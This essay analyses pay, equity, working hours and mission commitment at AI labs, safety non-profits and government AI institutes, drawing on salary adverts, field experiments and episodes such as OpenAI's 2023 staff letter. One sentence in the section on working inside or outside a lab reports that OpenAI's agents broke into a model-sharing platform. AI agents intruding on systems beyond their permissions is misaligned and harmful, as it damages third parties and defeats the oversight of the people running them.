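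About a quarter of the applicants weren't paying attention to the job descriptions, and Mas and Pallais corrected their estimates for this. They also gave a nationally representative sample similar choices and got similar answers. This is encouraging for surveying AI researchers about hypothetical job offers.

Call-centre work is very different from AI research, but applicants' choices did not vary detectably with their education or cognitive test scores. Researchers may therefore dislike weekend work as much as telephone interviewers do, although many surely enjoy their work more and may mind it less. Women cared more than men about working from home and avoiding irregular hours, especially if they had young children, so a lab that relies on weekend sprints probably loses some good candidates before making them an offer.

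### $1 million for 75 hours, or $700,000 for 45

Suppose a researcher who works 48 weeks a year can earn $1 million at 75 hours a week or $700,000 at 45.

| | Longer hours | Shorter hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Hours a year | 3,600 | 2,160 |
| Pay per hour | About $278 | About $324 |

The job with the larger salary pays less per hour. The extra 1,440 hours bring in $300,000, or about $208 an hour before tax.

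Mas and Pallais also offered some applicants a choice between a 40-hour week and a 50-hour week with the last ten hours paid at time and a half. 55% chose the longer week, so the average worker was close to indifferent at that rate. If the researcher wanted time and a half for the extra 30 hours a week, the job with longer hours would have to pay $1.4 million. Even that might be too little, since the seventy-fifth hour of a week is harder to give up than the fiftieth.

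An engineer who spoke to The Verge made a similar choice after hearing from friends that Meta's AI staff worked around the clock. He decided that a few hundred thousand dollars more was not worth it. Savings further weaken the appeal of higher pay. In the earlier model of wealth, the extra $300,000 gives someone who spreads $20 million of savings over 20 years less than half the satisfaction it gives someone with no savings.

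Equity can reverse the comparison. If $600,000 of the $1 million is private stock that later triples in value, the job with longer hours pays about $611 an hour. If the stock becomes worthless, it pays about $111. In The Pragmatic Engineer's view, most people would accept 80-hour weeks for one to three years if they could then walk away with $10 million. Over three years, at 48 weeks a year, that comes to about $868 an hour. If the chance of the payout is one in ten, the expected value is about $87 an hour on top of salary. Founders stand to make several times as much as their staff, so they have a stronger reason to push for long hours.

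### Are long hours easier to accept, or easier to demand?

A researcher who values free time at $324 an hour would not normally give it up for $208, but would if they valued an hour of the lab's work at $116 or more for its own sake. Besley and Ghatak's model similarly predicts that workers who believe in an employer's mission will put in effort for less pay. On this view, nobody is exploiting these workers, because they get what they want.

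Some people enjoy the work. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) describes the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson, who no longer has time for social media and gets a similar thrill from his colleagues' theories and experiments on the company's internal chat. His enjoyment could come from curiosity or from belief in a mission.

Weng's guilt about resting is harder to fit into that account. When a team believes its work could affect the future of humanity, going home at six can look like a lack of commitment. A person who would prefer to work 50 hours a week may work 70 to show that they care. Their colleagues then need to work 70 to look equally committed. Everyone ends up working longer without seeming more committed than before, and the lab gets the extra hours without requiring them.

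But employers can get long hours without a safety mission. Meta and Google staff also describe working nights and weekends, and the start-up employees hoping for $10 million could be motivated by the payout alone. The former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews and sudden layoffs, and fear of losing a job affects people whether or not they believe in the mission. Competition between labs is therefore probably the main cause of the long hours. Belief in the mission may still make them harder to refuse, particularly for someone who thinks a less careful rival will win if their own lab slows down.

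A lab could find out how much of this long work is voluntary. It could stop managers from rewarding long hours in performance reviews, close the office on Sundays for a few months and see how many people keep working at home. If hours fell sharply and people were happier, the lab had been demanding more work than employees who believe in its mission wanted to do.

Shorter hours would not remove every source of strain. The Korean newspaper ETNews, summarising a Financial Times report of September 2026, said that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had taken leave because of mental distress, and it linked anxiety and burnout among such researchers to the dangers they study. The people who take those dangers most seriously may find the work hardest to bear, and they are also the people a mission-driven employer most wants to hire.

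## How do non-profits and government bodies hire without equity?

The highest salary on the pay scale at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertises at least £260,000 for an alignment researcher in London. Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit that studies how AI systems might act against their developers, advertises up to $850,000 for a researcher. Neither AISI nor Redwood can offer shares, but Redwood depends on donors and doesn't have to follow a government pay scale as AISI does.

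### Advertised pay

METR's salaries have risen quickly. It offered $158,000 to $276,000 in an advert apparently from late 2023, and offers $250,000 to $450,000 in *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. It says it might pay very experienced candidates much more. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", which is roughly true, since OpenAI offers $295,000 to $445,000 in *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026).

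Redwood offers researchers $350,000 to $850,000, according to *Redwood Research*, a listing on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Anthropic advertised the same range for its interpretability post in about May 2026. Redwood also offers an IT administrator at least $250,000, more than the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers a research scientist. CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a range of $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025. Two months later, *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026), an advert from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, listed a range about 1% higher.

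The table compares the midpoint of each body's pay range with that of Anthropic's alignment post in the same country. The UK AISI figures come from its job listing *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed to applicants in September 2026. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists Anthropic's London pay range as £260,000 to £370,000.

| Employer | Advertised salary | Anthropic's salary | Gap at the midpoint | Anthropic's midpoint ÷ employer's |
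| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | $250,000–$450,000 | $350,000–$500,000 | $75,000 | 1.2 |
| Redwood Research | $350,000–$850,000 | $350,000–$500,000 | Redwood pays $175,000 more | 0.7 |
| CAISI | $121,785–$197,200 | $350,000–$500,000 | About $266,000 | 2.7 |
| AISI | £65,000–£145,000 | £260,000–£370,000 | £210,000 | 3.0 |

Midpoints are a rough guide, because AISI's scale starts with fairly junior staff and the top of Redwood's range may be for one or two exceptional hires. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. At the top salary, base pay is only about half the total, so the pension adds about £21,600.

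Equity makes a much bigger difference. Anthropic's stock costs averaged about $830,000 a year per employee in the third quarter of 2026. Adding that to Anthropic's salary widens its lead over METR from $75,000 to about $905,000, making its package 3.6 times METR's. Redwood goes from paying $175,000 more than Anthropic to paying $655,000 less, and Anthropic's package rises to almost 8 times CAISI's. These totals are approximate, since the average covers all of Anthropic's staff and a new recruit's grant could be quite different.

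Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation in January 2026 and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It reserved two seats on its planned board for directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It published no salaries with the announcement, so the gap between its pay and the labs' is unknown. It can now issue shares to staff, and those who accept them will have a financial interest in selling its safety products.

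### Access, authority and shorter commitments

Government bodies offer some things that a lab can't. AISI tells applicants that they will have a direct line to the prime minister's office, access to several frontier models before release, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Its researchers can also publish, and they can compare models from competing companies, whereas a researcher at Anthropic gets early access to Anthropic's models.

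Public bodies can also make it easier to join for a limited time. In an older advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, AISI asked for at least 24 months. Based on the midpoint gap, a researcher would earn £420,000 less in salary over two years at AISI than at Anthropic. AISI also accepts secondments, in which someone works there on loan from another employer. Secondees who stay on that employer's payroll may not have to take a pay cut. CAISI has arrangements for guest researchers.

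Government posts can have conditions, though, that put candidates off or rule them out regardless of pay. AISI's biological models post requires a security clearance that usually calls for about ten years of residence in Britain. CAISI's research post is open only to American citizens. For a technical post, CAISI also requires a drug test and may impose a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person serves the public interest.

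AISI has not raised its pay in line with the labs'. Total salaries at its two lowest advertised grades are the same as in the older advert, while the top of Anthropic's London range has risen by £100,000 since the company's advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*.

### Who joins, and who goes to a lab?

There is little public evidence of how many people turn these employers down. CAISI filled the technical post under a special hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", which suggests recruitment is difficult. UK AISI's *Careers* page quotes praise from a former chief scientist and a former research director, but there is no sign that either left over pay.

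The best data on early careers come from MATS, a research programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors. According to MATS, 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. Its latest figure is 75%, for those who finished before 2026. Both the 80% and the 75% include people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and people at METR or AISI, so they don't show how many chose a non-profit over a lab.

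An earlier survey covered 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes, 46% of the total. Richards reported that 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. MATS listed two others who did so but had answered too late to be included in the statistics, and counting them would raise the figure to 3 out of 74, or 4%. Of the job-seekers who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, but the other 36% may have included people who received none.

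A 2025 MATS survey asked respondents about their employers, but the results are hard to use. In one group, MATS recorded all 18 respondents at a frontier lab and 94% at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap. People who are doing well are also more likely to reply.

Labs also run their own programmes for newcomers. Anthropic says more than 200 people have been through its fellowship since early 2025, and that it hired over 40% of the first cohort full-time. After watching someone work for several months, a lab can confidently offer them a job with equity before a non-profit has interviewed them.

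### Should they pay more?

Much of this debate has taken place among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers and who fund and staff many AI safety groups. *Remuneration in effective altruism* argues that higher pay is usually worth its cost because effective altruists respond to money much as other people do. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* adds that employers that cap wages should expect a shortage of workers.

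The most obvious objection to raising salaries is that the raise also goes to people who would have worked there anyway. Suppose a non-profit employs 20 researchers at $200,000 and could attract five more by paying everyone $300,000. The extra cost is $2 million for the existing staff and $1.5 million for the new ones, or $700,000 per additional researcher. But if ten of the existing staff would otherwise have left for labs, the raise leaves the non-profit with 25 people instead of 10. It then spends $5.5 million more on wages than it would have without the raise, or about $367,000 for each of the 15 people it gained or kept. The case for the raise depends heavily on how many people are close to leaving.

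Supporters of higher pay also reply that committed staff can ask for less or donate the difference. Some would, but they would lose part of any raise to income tax before they could donate it, and the non-profit's donors might have preferred to choose the cause themselves.

Opponents of high pay also worry about whom it attracts. A reply to *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* frames this as an argument about costly signals, in which people show that they share an organisation's values by accepting less pay. The reply casts doubt on this because many people in the wider charity world would accept low pay without sharing those values, while some committed people would not. Experiments on pay and motivation are relevant, but few involve people who could earn $1 million elsewhere.

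Low pay also skews hiring toward wealthier people. In the earlier model of savings, someone with no savings would choose CAISI's midpoint salary over Anthropic's only if they valued CAISI's mission at least 0.98 more on the model's scale. For someone with $1 million saved, a difference of 0.21 would be enough. A parent with a mortgage or a graduate with large debts may therefore turn down a public post that a richer but less committed colleague accepts.

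Higher pay would probably help most in recruiting senior researchers. There is no shortage of beginners, as about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in one recent MATS programme. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical organisations lacked experienced people to supervise newcomers, even when they had money. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight safety organisations in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. A non-profit that hires one good supervisor at $600,000 may be able to employ several juniors it would otherwise have turned away.

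Better data would help settle the argument. A commenter on *Offering higher salaries than social sector peers* suggested that two large charitable organisations publish statistics on their staff's previous and later jobs and salaries. If most of these staff would otherwise have worked in the private sector, high salaries are probably attracting people the charities would have missed. If most would have worked for another charity at lower pay, donors may be spending more just to move people between good causes.

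### Working inside or outside a lab

Supporters of working inside a lab argue that whoever builds the most powerful AI needs an excellent safety team, and that some research requires full access to frontier models. Engineers who put safety measures into a commercial model have to reduce harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and MATS concluded from its interviews that nobody can study this work outside frontier labs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* similarly tells applicants that the most important AI research will be "big science", done by one team on a few large projects.

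Supporters of working outside the labs argue that society needs people who can judge a lab without depending on it for pay. An employee who finds a serious fault may persuade managers to fix it, but they can also decide not to publish the finding. Owning shares in the lab also gives staff a reason to hope that the fault is minor. AISI tells applicants that "governments are critical for advanced AI going well", and a lab employee has no public authority over rival companies. Some supporters also object to helping a lab at all, because safer models are easier to sell and the profits pay for more powerful ones.

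The strongest argument against working for a non-profit or government body is probably that outsiders have less access than lab employees. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught problems like this, because they arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to work within the labs with the same access as employees. This would remove much of the technical advantage of being an employee, but evaluators may hesitate to criticise a lab if their access depends on its goodwill. A law guaranteeing access would reduce that problem.

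The choice also depends on what work the person wants to do. Someone who wants to change how Claude is trained should probably work at Anthropic, but someone who wants to tell a government whether to believe Anthropic's claims about Claude should work elsewhere.

### Donated Anthropic shares

Anthropic's listing could allow safety groups to pay more. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation. Its co-founders' pledge adds $112 billion, and the donation match increases what employees can give. A thousandth of the co-founders' pledge would pay 50 researchers $600,000 a year each for almost four years.

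Safety groups may receive only a small part of this money, because many donors prefer global health or animal welfare, and the lock-up delays many employees' gifts. If the number of experienced supervisors stays about the same, extra donations could raise supervisors' pay without adding many researchers. A group that sets permanent salaries based on a high share price might have to lay people off when the price falls.

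Donated shares also create a conflict of interest for any group that assesses Anthropic while holding them. Suppose an evaluator holds $100 million of the shares and finds that a new model is dangerous. If publishing the finding would lower the share price by 5%, the evaluator would lose $5 million, enough to employ eight researchers for a year at $600,000 each. It might still publish the finding, but outsiders would have reason to doubt its favourable reports.

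Selling the shares on receipt removes the direct stake but not the hope of further gifts from Anthropic's staff, who will have less to give if the share price falls and may not want to fund a harsh critic. Financial ties can also be less direct. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the couple behind Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but the non-profit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

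Individual recruits can also have a conflict of interest if they own shares in the companies they assess. A former Anthropic employee with $10 million of shares can easily afford to work at METR, but a 5% fall in the share price would cost them $500,000, more than a year's pay at the middle of METR's range. CAISI requires technical staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and then every year. A non-profit could go further and make evaluators sell their shares in the companies they assess, but a recruit who expects the price to double would see that as a further pay cut on top of the one they took to join.

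## Does high pay change who joins and how they act?

In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining Anthropic for the right reasons. Axios also wrote in another article that he worried recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. Each article cites one unnamed source, quite possibly the same person, and other outlets repeated the claim without adding their own sources.

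The story drew a lot of mockery. One widely shared reply, quoted by The Next Web, was "Breaking: people work for money". The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. But a lab could reasonably worry about this whether or not Amodei does.

High pay could weaken a lab's commitment to its mission by changing who applies or how people act once they join. For instance, employees who own shares in the company may be reluctant to criticise it. A lab can address the first problem by choosing more carefully among applicants, but that won't help much if owning shares changes people after they join.

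### Three field experiments on selection

Economists have studied how a job's terms affect who applies by advertising the same public-service job on different terms in different places. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) describes an experiment with a Mexican government programme that wanted to hire 350 people to improve public services in poor and violent areas. In 2011 the programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at another 41. Applicants sat a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service.

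The higher wage attracted more capable applicants. They had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service, roughly enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The share who accepted a job offer rose from 43% to 58%. The motivation scores are the weakest evidence here, because applicants had a reason to exaggerate their public spirit to get the job, and a stronger reason where it paid more. The researchers did not measure how well the recruits worked.

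*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising higher pay put off the most public-spirited candidates for a job in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women in 315 villages for a new part-time job that combined basic health care with selling goods such as soap and salt. The women would earn a margin on their sales, with no base pay. Depending on the village, BRAC's leaflets advertised earnings of "up to" 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), "up to" 30,000, or "at least" 7,000. All three figures came from what existing workers earned, so the leaflets could change candidates' expectations without changing the pay scheme.

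When adverts for community service providers in Uganda gave different earnings figures, the highest figure attracted 36% more applicants than the lowest, but women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply. Recruits who had seen higher figures visited fewer households and, when given the chance to donate privately to a health charity, were more likely to give nothing (Deserranno, 2015, *Does higher pay always attract better candidates?*). After two years, about 33% of recruits from the highest-paying adverts had quit, compared with 19% from the lowest, based on the differences reported in J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

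*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 Zambia's government was hiring health workers to visit homes in remote areas. Its posters, which didn't mention a wage, used the line "boost your career" in half of 48 districts and "Want to serve your community?" in the other half.

This experiment separates selection from influence unusually well. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied. To check this, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the job's benefits. On arrival, people from the career-poster districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did, but after training the two groups answered alike.

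The career poster attracted applicants who were on average more able and less public-spirited. But the most able applicants were equally public-spirited in both groups, and the hiring panels favoured ability. The recruits from the career-poster districts were therefore as public-spirited as the others and did better work. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. By 2019 only 5 of the original 307 health workers had applied to train for a higher post.

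| Effect of the better reward | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward advertised | A third more salary | Much higher possible earnings | A career in the health service |
| Average applicant's public spirit | Slightly higher | Lower | Lower |
| Recruits' public spirit | No separate figure | Lower | The same |
| Recruits' work | Not studied | Worse | Better |

### Why the results differ

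The Ugandan women knew little about the job, so they used the pay to judge what it was like. Where BRAC advertised the highest earnings, 47% thought making money took priority over social goals such as improving health, compared with 40% elsewhere. A woman who wanted to help her neighbours might reasonably have concluded that the job was mostly selling goods such as soap. Mexican applicants had less reason to draw a similar conclusion from a higher government salary.

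Some of the Ugandan recruits may also have quit because their pay disappointed them. A recruit who expected $59 a month and earned $9 had reason to leave regardless of her values. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's finding that recruits who earned less than they expected were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out.

Who joins also depends on how the employer chooses among applicants. BRAC had only two or three applicants for each vacancy, so it could not be very selective. Zambia's panels could hire the most able applicants, and Ashraf and colleagues' theory explains why this protected the panels.

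To apply their reasoning to an AI lab, suppose researchers value its mission at anything from nothing to $1 million a year. If the lab pays $500,000, someone who could earn $1.4 million elsewhere will join only if the mission is worth at least $900,000 to them. If the lab pays $1 million, the same person will join if the mission is worth at least $400,000. So at a given level of ability, higher pay attracts people who care less about the mission. But it also attracts more able people, who could earn $1.9 million elsewhere, if they value the mission at $900,000 or more. If the lab hires the most able applicants, it gets these people and its hires are as committed as before, but if it picks applicants at random, its hires will be somewhat less committed.

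This protection disappears if the lab pays as much as anyone else. If it offers $2 million, a researcher with a $1.9 million offer elsewhere can join without caring about the mission. Like Zambia's health service, Anthropic chooses the ablest people from a large pool, but if it really pays the highest salaries in the industry, joining no longer shows that its best applicants care about the mission.

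The signal that Deserranno found is probably weaker at a famous lab like Anthropic, because candidates already know a lot about it and learn little from its salaries. It could matter more at an unknown safety start-up. The work also differs. A charity can count household visits, but a lab might most need its staff's commitment on the rare occasions when someone has to object to a profitable release, and none of the three experiments measured that kind of behaviour.

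### Asking candidates about a worthless share price

Anthropic tries to select directly for belief in its mission. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions, so other applicants remember a milder version about safety and revenue. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced.

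The Decoder, citing Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that failing the culture interview all but ends an application. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has held culture interviews since "day one". The question about the stock seems to be newer. Two former employees said it was not part of the process before, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, date it to 2025.

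Candidates can easily guess what Anthropic hopes to hear, because *Join the team*, its page for applicants, lists "Put the mission first" among the company's values. They can also rehearse. The question about the stock is on Blind, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, though much of that presumably goes on the technical interviews.

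Higher pay gives candidates more reason to prepare for interviews. If a job is worth $1 million more to someone than their next best option, $4,000 of coaching is worth buying even if it raises their chance of an offer by only half a percentage point.

Suppose half of the technically qualified candidates believe in the mission, and the interview passes 90% of them and 30% of the rest. Believers then make up 75% of those who pass. If the others rehearse their answers and their pass rate rises to 70%, believers' share falls to 56%. If high pay has also changed the pool so that only 20% of candidates believe in the mission, believers make up 24% of those who pass. The interview still raises their share slightly, from 20% to 24%, but most of the people who pass don't believe in the mission.

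The question may also penalise honest candidates, since a practised liar could answer it without trouble. One Blind user reported telling an interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Plenty of committed people would be unhappy too, especially those who planned to give their shares to safety charities.

A better test would be to ask candidates to give something up, as Greg Brockman considered doing with Andrew Tulloch in 2016. Anthropic could let recruits choose between its standard package and a smaller one, though those who plan to donate their pay would have a good reason to take the larger. A candidate's record from before the lab's shares were valuable is also hard to fake. Five years of badly paid safety research are better evidence of motivation than an hour of conversation, even if some of those years were an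 investment in a career.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

It is harder to study how pay changes the way employees act than how it changes who joins, because nobody assigns equity to lab employees at random. The best-known case began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. By Monday, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated him (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Microsoft had offered to employ them all.

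Many OpenAI employees had money at stake when the board fired Sam Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had not yet wired the money and judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) had also reported that the sale was in doubt. The board brought Altman back the following Tuesday night, and *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale would go ahead.

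OpenAI's staff stood to lose a lot by carrying out their threat to move to Microsoft, which suggests that many did not mean it. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) describes Business Insider interviews that found little enthusiasm for Microsoft, partly because of its bureaucracy and partly because of the money people would lose. According to Wccftech, a former employee called the threat a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign. Once nearly everyone had signed, anyone who held out would have been conspicuous if Altman returned.

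Equity can't fully explain why about 91% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter calling for Sam Altman's return. If more than 9% of employees were too new to have shares to sell, some signatories stood to gain nothing from the planned share sale. People also feared for a company they had helped to build, and many liked Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

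The case should still worry anyone who relies on a mission to restrain a company. OpenAI's non-profit board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, a priority that employees had accepted in writing. When the board used its power, nearly all of them opposed it. They may have thought the board was harming the mission, but they also had a financial reason to oppose it. OpenAI could learn something about which mattered more by comparing the share of employees with large equity holdings who signed the letter with the share among those who had none.

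### Exit agreements and vested shares

OpenAI also used equity to discourage criticism directly. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars, according to Piper's article as quoted by Futurism.

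Under these terms, a person with $2 million of vested equity risked losing all of it by speaking out, and the amount at risk grew whenever OpenAI's valuation did. The threat didn't depend on changing anyone's views about AI safety, so it worked on people who had joined for the mission as well as those who had joined for the money.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which Altman replied that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that he had not known about the provision. Days later, Vox published documents in which he and other senior executives had signed off on such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures don't prove that he knew about the provision, because a chief executive can sign a document without reading every clause.

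OpenAI dropped the terms on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from their promises and had told them it would not cancel any vested units. It is hard to know how much criticism the agreements had prevented, because people who stayed silent left no record. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders, put his equity at risk by leaving without signing.

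### The letters of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. The number of signatories suggests that equity does not prevent employees from supporting measures that might slow their employers down.

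Anthropic's staff, whose shares had risen most, were also the most willing to sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn for total staff numbers.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

But signing carried very little risk. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The signatories also didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that a lab acting alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want rules that bind everyone. Such rules might even protect the leading labs' positions and the value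 of their employees' shares. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, thought the wording was far too soft.

At OpenAI, 91% of staff signed in 2023, when a share sale was at risk, and 3.3% signed in 2026. The two figures are not fairly comparable, because the company seemed to be collapsing in 2023 and the organisers apparently concentrated on senior people in 2026.

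Some signatories went well beyond the shared text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". A ban would presumably destroy much of the value of OpenAI's stock, so his statement is better evidence than his signature that a person can hold equity and still speak against their financial interest.

Signing an earlier letter, about military uses of AI, also required more of employees, because it meant opposing revenue that their own companies wanted. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on such uses while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the US military that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

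### Does wealth make people freer?

Savings make it easier to resign or risk dismissal, a benefit that critics of high pay tend to overlook. A researcher who spends $200,000 a year and has sold $10 million of shares could live on the proceeds for 50 years, even without interest. A colleague with no savings and a mortgage needs the next month's salary, and may keep quiet for that reason alone. Rich employees can also pay for work that their lab would rather not fund, and Anthropic's donation match increases what they can give.

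On this view, making employees rich quickly would make them more willing to challenge their lab. Sutskever, a billionaire thanks to his OpenAI stake, signed the 2026 statement, and so did Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI founder. A few famous signatories are weak evidence about everyone else, but their signing is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth reliably keeps employees quiet.

Employees' freedom to object depends more on the form of their wealth than on the amount. Money from shares they have already sold can only make them freer. Vested shares that they can't yet sell leave them hoping for a high price. Unvested shares tie them to the lab most tightly, because they would lose those shares if fired. An Anthropic researcher with $10 million of unvested shares may therefore be less free to object than one with $1 million in the bank. Many employees will become freer as their shares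 vest and the lock-up ends.

Freedom to leave could still weaken the lab's commitment to its mission. If the early employees who care most about safety use their money to leave, their replacements will have applied when the lab was already known for high pay. Those who leave can criticise the lab in public or fund its critics, but they will no longer take part in its decisions about whether to release a model.
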